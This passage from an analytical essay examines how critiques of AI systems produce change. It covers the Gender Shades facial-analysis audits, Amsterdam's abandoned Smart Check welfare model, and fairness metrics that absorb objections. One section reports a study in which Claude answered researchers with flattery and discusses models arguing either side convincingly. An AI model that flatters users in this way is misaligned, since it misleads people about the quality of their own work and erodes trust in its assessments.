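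Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, makes a harsher charge, which he calls "criti-hype". As Offert and Dhaliwal explain it, critics need worrying developments to write about, and companies can use the same worries to make their products look more powerful than they are. Someone who warns that an algorithm can read people's characters has accepted the sales pitch. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since complained that researchers who publicly condemn the harms of technology often study newly hyped products that aren't yet widely used instead. But a warning about a real ability isn't hype, and many abilities that sounded like hype in 2021 are now real. Vinsel's advice to start with existing harms is easier to accept, and critics of facial analysis had already followed it.

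### Naming the companies

In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They had tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program is called Face++, on photographs of parliamentarians with lighter and darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the error rate for the group with the most errors minus the rate for the group with the fewest, in percentage points:

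| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

In 2018 all five programs still made the most mistakes on women with darker skin, but the three named companies had reduced their error rates on this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The auditors had followed a procedure from computer security, sending the results privately to the companies in December 2017 before publishing the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version within 66 days of the private warning, and the other two took just over six months.

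Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't show how much they improved without being named. Their gaps in 2018 look like those of the named companies a year earlier, as one would expect if naming made a difference. IBM and Microsoft provide better evidence, because both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 16.97 per cent.

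The updated programs still assumed that every face is male or female. The auditors needed the same two categories to count mistakes, so they couldn't count it as an error when a program labeled someone who is neither a man nor a woman. The updates also applied only to gender classification. In 2019, a US government agency tested 189 face-recognition programs and found that those for checking whether two photographs show the same person produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

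An audit can even do harm. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns about auditing facial analysis and warns auditors not to add to the audited system's harm. For example, IBM responded to an audit by building a more diverse collection of faces to address its errors. It took the photographs from Flickr, whose users could not have known they were contributing to a facial-recognition dataset.

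The companies made a much larger concession in June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to the police until a federal law governed it. Campaigners and politicians had already cited Gender Shades as evidence when they asked for restrictions. But the companies acted only after mass protests against racism, so most of the pressure came from sources other than the audit.

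### A city that listened to its critics

Amsterdam tried to answer its critics before launching its welfare AI. Dutch officials had previously used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what the city did differently.

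The city's model, Smart Check, gave each welfare application a risk score. If it worked, it would replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send to investigators. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to follow. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

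They also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In response to its objections, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed age. But the Council wanted the city to drop the whole project. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

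A hypothetical example shows why the second objection is serious. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 30 of them fraudulently, and a model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent applications and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so a larger share of the applications it flagged should have had something wrong with them. But the city's investigators already found nothing wrong in more than half of their cases.

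In its first bias test, in May 2022, Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, although nationality wasn't among its inputs. The city then reweighted the training data. If 30 of 100 non-Western applicants and 20 of 100 Western ones had made errors, a common version of this technique would count each of the 30 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 20 as 1.25. It would also adjust the error-free cases, so that both groups had a weighted error rate of 25 per cent. After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

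Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that this balance might hide other imbalances. The model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. The city went ahead with a pilot, which ran from April to July 2023, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms.

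The pilot ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed scrutiny. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists found that it was also biased against applicants with children, which the city had not checked. Reweighting may have failed because it balances a model using past investigations, and new applicants may not resemble the people caseworkers chose to investigate. Chance could also have affected the figures, since each subgroup was fairly small.

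In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a model with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, one of the city's welfare policy advisers, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

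Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, as the critics had wanted, but mostly because of how it performed, whereas the Council had objected to profiling applicants at all. Applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city's tests had shown that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". As of June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

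Better safeguards might not have satisfied the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports on a study in which benefit recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly.

Two American cases from 2026 suggest that governments often react more slowly than this. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI, even though the state comptroller had followed up on them. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California officials declared six high-risk systems in use after declaring none the year before, when they should have declared some of the six. Outsiders can't question the assumptions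 in a system if they don't know that the government is using it.

### How an objection becomes a metric

Amsterdam's officials responded to an objection to profiling by making the profiles more even. OpenAI similarly answered complaints about DALL·E 2 by adding words to prompts. Some scholars think machine learning practitioners usually treat critics this way, turning an objection into a measurement or a patch and leaving the rest unaddressed.

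*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critiques of fairness research and finds nine main themes, one of which is the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation. After the COMPAS dispute, researchers developed many statistical definitions of fairness, and IBM and Google released free software for working on bias. Weinberg cites Ben Green and Lily Hu, who object that a program can satisfy any of these definitions while serving an unfair purpose. Green adds that COMPAS is biased towards locking people up, because courts have detailed records of reoffending but nobody has measured most alternatives to prison in a form a model could learn from.

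Weinberg also recounts an older example from the historian Rodrigo Ochigame. When US civil-rights and feminist activists said that insurers should not set prices by sorting people into risk groups, the industry replied with "actuarial fairness", presenting fairness as a technical matter of predicting each group's costs correctly. If women as a group cost an insurer 20 per cent more than men, for example, charging every woman 20 per cent more would be fair in this sense. The debate moved from whether insurers should price by group to whether their predictions were accurate.

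Weinberg's survey came out of a similar arrangement. It was part of a research programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon, and Weinberg acknowledges that the programme's explicit goal was to promote the acceptance of AI. The survey is critical of the industry despite this sponsorship, but a company that helps to fund its critics can still point to them as evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

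Moss's anthropology dissertation, *The Objective Function* (2021), is based on nearly two years of fieldwork at a machine learning research lab in New York, at training courses and at conferences. Moss concludes that the field has "assimilated" attempts to limit its authority, including AI ethics and fairness research, and still resists accountability to anyone outside it. At one meeting, a senior researcher told colleagues, without irony, that "your objective function is subjective". (An objective function is the formula that a model learns to optimise.) The researcher added that the more fully they described their objective, the easier it would be to automate everything else. The researcher already accepted the point that a critic might have tried to prove, and treated it as a reason to write a better specification.

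This explains why exposure can leave engineers unmoved, but Moss's conclusion seems too strong for every case. Amsterdam absorbed its critics' objections into a bias test, and an elected official cancelled the model after it failed. Without an agreed measure, de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, could more easily have got the extra 12 months of testing he wanted. Facial analysis also began making fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women because someone had turned a complaint into a number. Absorbing an objection does the most damage when people treat the part they measured as the whole objection.

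### When a model writes its own critique

Language models may take absorption further, because a user can ask a model to criticise itself. Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, argues that this puts ideology critique in question. If models can flood the culture with convincing academic analysis, including analysis of themselves, it becomes harder to distinguish the surface of a text from the reality behind it. Critics also can't rule out that machine-written text has shaped their own judgement. Berry therefore calls for "recursive critique", which would examine how these systems change the basis for critique itself.

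A small experiment in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) illustrates what Berry means. The researchers had Claude write a review of 31 academic papers, and the result was polite and uncritical. They then asked Claude to compare it with their own review of the same papers. Claude answered, with some flattery, that theirs was more critical and more aware of political economy. It also suggested that training had led models to avoid controversy and present "balanced" views. The researchers found this analysis remarkably precise, and it matched their own.

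The researchers started this inquiry, though. They had noticed the blandness, supplied a better review and asked Claude for criticism. Their agreement with the answer is also weak evidence that it was right, because a flattering model would give much the same answer whether or not their review was better. Suppose that a model calls its own text uncritical in 90 per cent of the cases where this is true and in 85 per cent of the cases where it isn't. Its answer would then multiply the odds that the text is uncritical by only 90/85, or about 1.06. Pradhan and colleagues found that six models could argue almost perfectly for whichever side they were assigned, so a reader can't learn much from how well a model argues.

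Claude's explanation of its blandness might still be true. A researcher could test it by comparing versions of the model from before and after post-training, as others have done to study models' political opinions. The result would be equally strong evidence whether a person or a machine had suggested the explanation. The error rates that Raji and Buolamwini reported would also be just as damaging if a chatbot had drafted the report.

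Berry's argument is therefore strongest against critique that persuades mainly through its prose. If anyone can generate a fluent exposé of capitalism in a minute, readers have less reason to take the next one seriously. *AI Sprints* (2025) adds that researchers may find it harder to keep a critical distance because model outputs resemble human reasoning. A company could also benefit from a product that readily produces admissions of bias, because a user who reads a thoughtful one may feel that somebody is dealing with the problem.

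### What accompanied change

Interpretability researchers also have trouble acting on what they find. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias from four models' hiring decisions, but no developer has to do the same. Technical researchers can also turn an objection into a metric. Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction for gender bias succeeded by their own measure but left most of the bias in place. Offert and Dhaliwal even suspect that explainable AI, a field that develops tools for explaining models, has its own interest in hype, and they quote IBM's web page on the subject, which calls black-box models "impossible to interpret". Interpretability does have one practical advantage, because some of its researchers work for developers and can change a model themselves.

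When critics got a change, they could usually point to a particular company or official with the power to make it. Gender Shades named three competing companies, and in Amsterdam one official could end the pilot. The fault was also measurable, so other people could check both the complaint and the repair. Finally, there was an alternative to the faulty system. The facial-analysis companies could train better programs, the maker of the hospital software could predict health as well as cost, and Amsterdam still had its caseworkers.

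Outside pressure mattered for facial analysis and in Amsterdam, where officials remembered the national scandal and expected criticism from other parties. It seems to have mattered less elsewhere. The maker of the hospital software tested a new target after researchers contacted it, and ImageNet's team had begun its review before the public took much notice. New York had a responsible government and pressure from an official auditor, but still carried out only part of the recommendations. A handful of cases can't show which of these conditions matter most, especially since people are more likely to study and remember an exposure that had some effect.

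The same conditions favour narrow complaints. People who think a city should not profile welfare applicants at all have no error rate to report, and their demand may leave officials with nothing to replace the model with. De Zwart did suggest an alternative, an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. Amsterdam couldn't have trained it on its 3,400 investigations, because those records contained only people who had applied.
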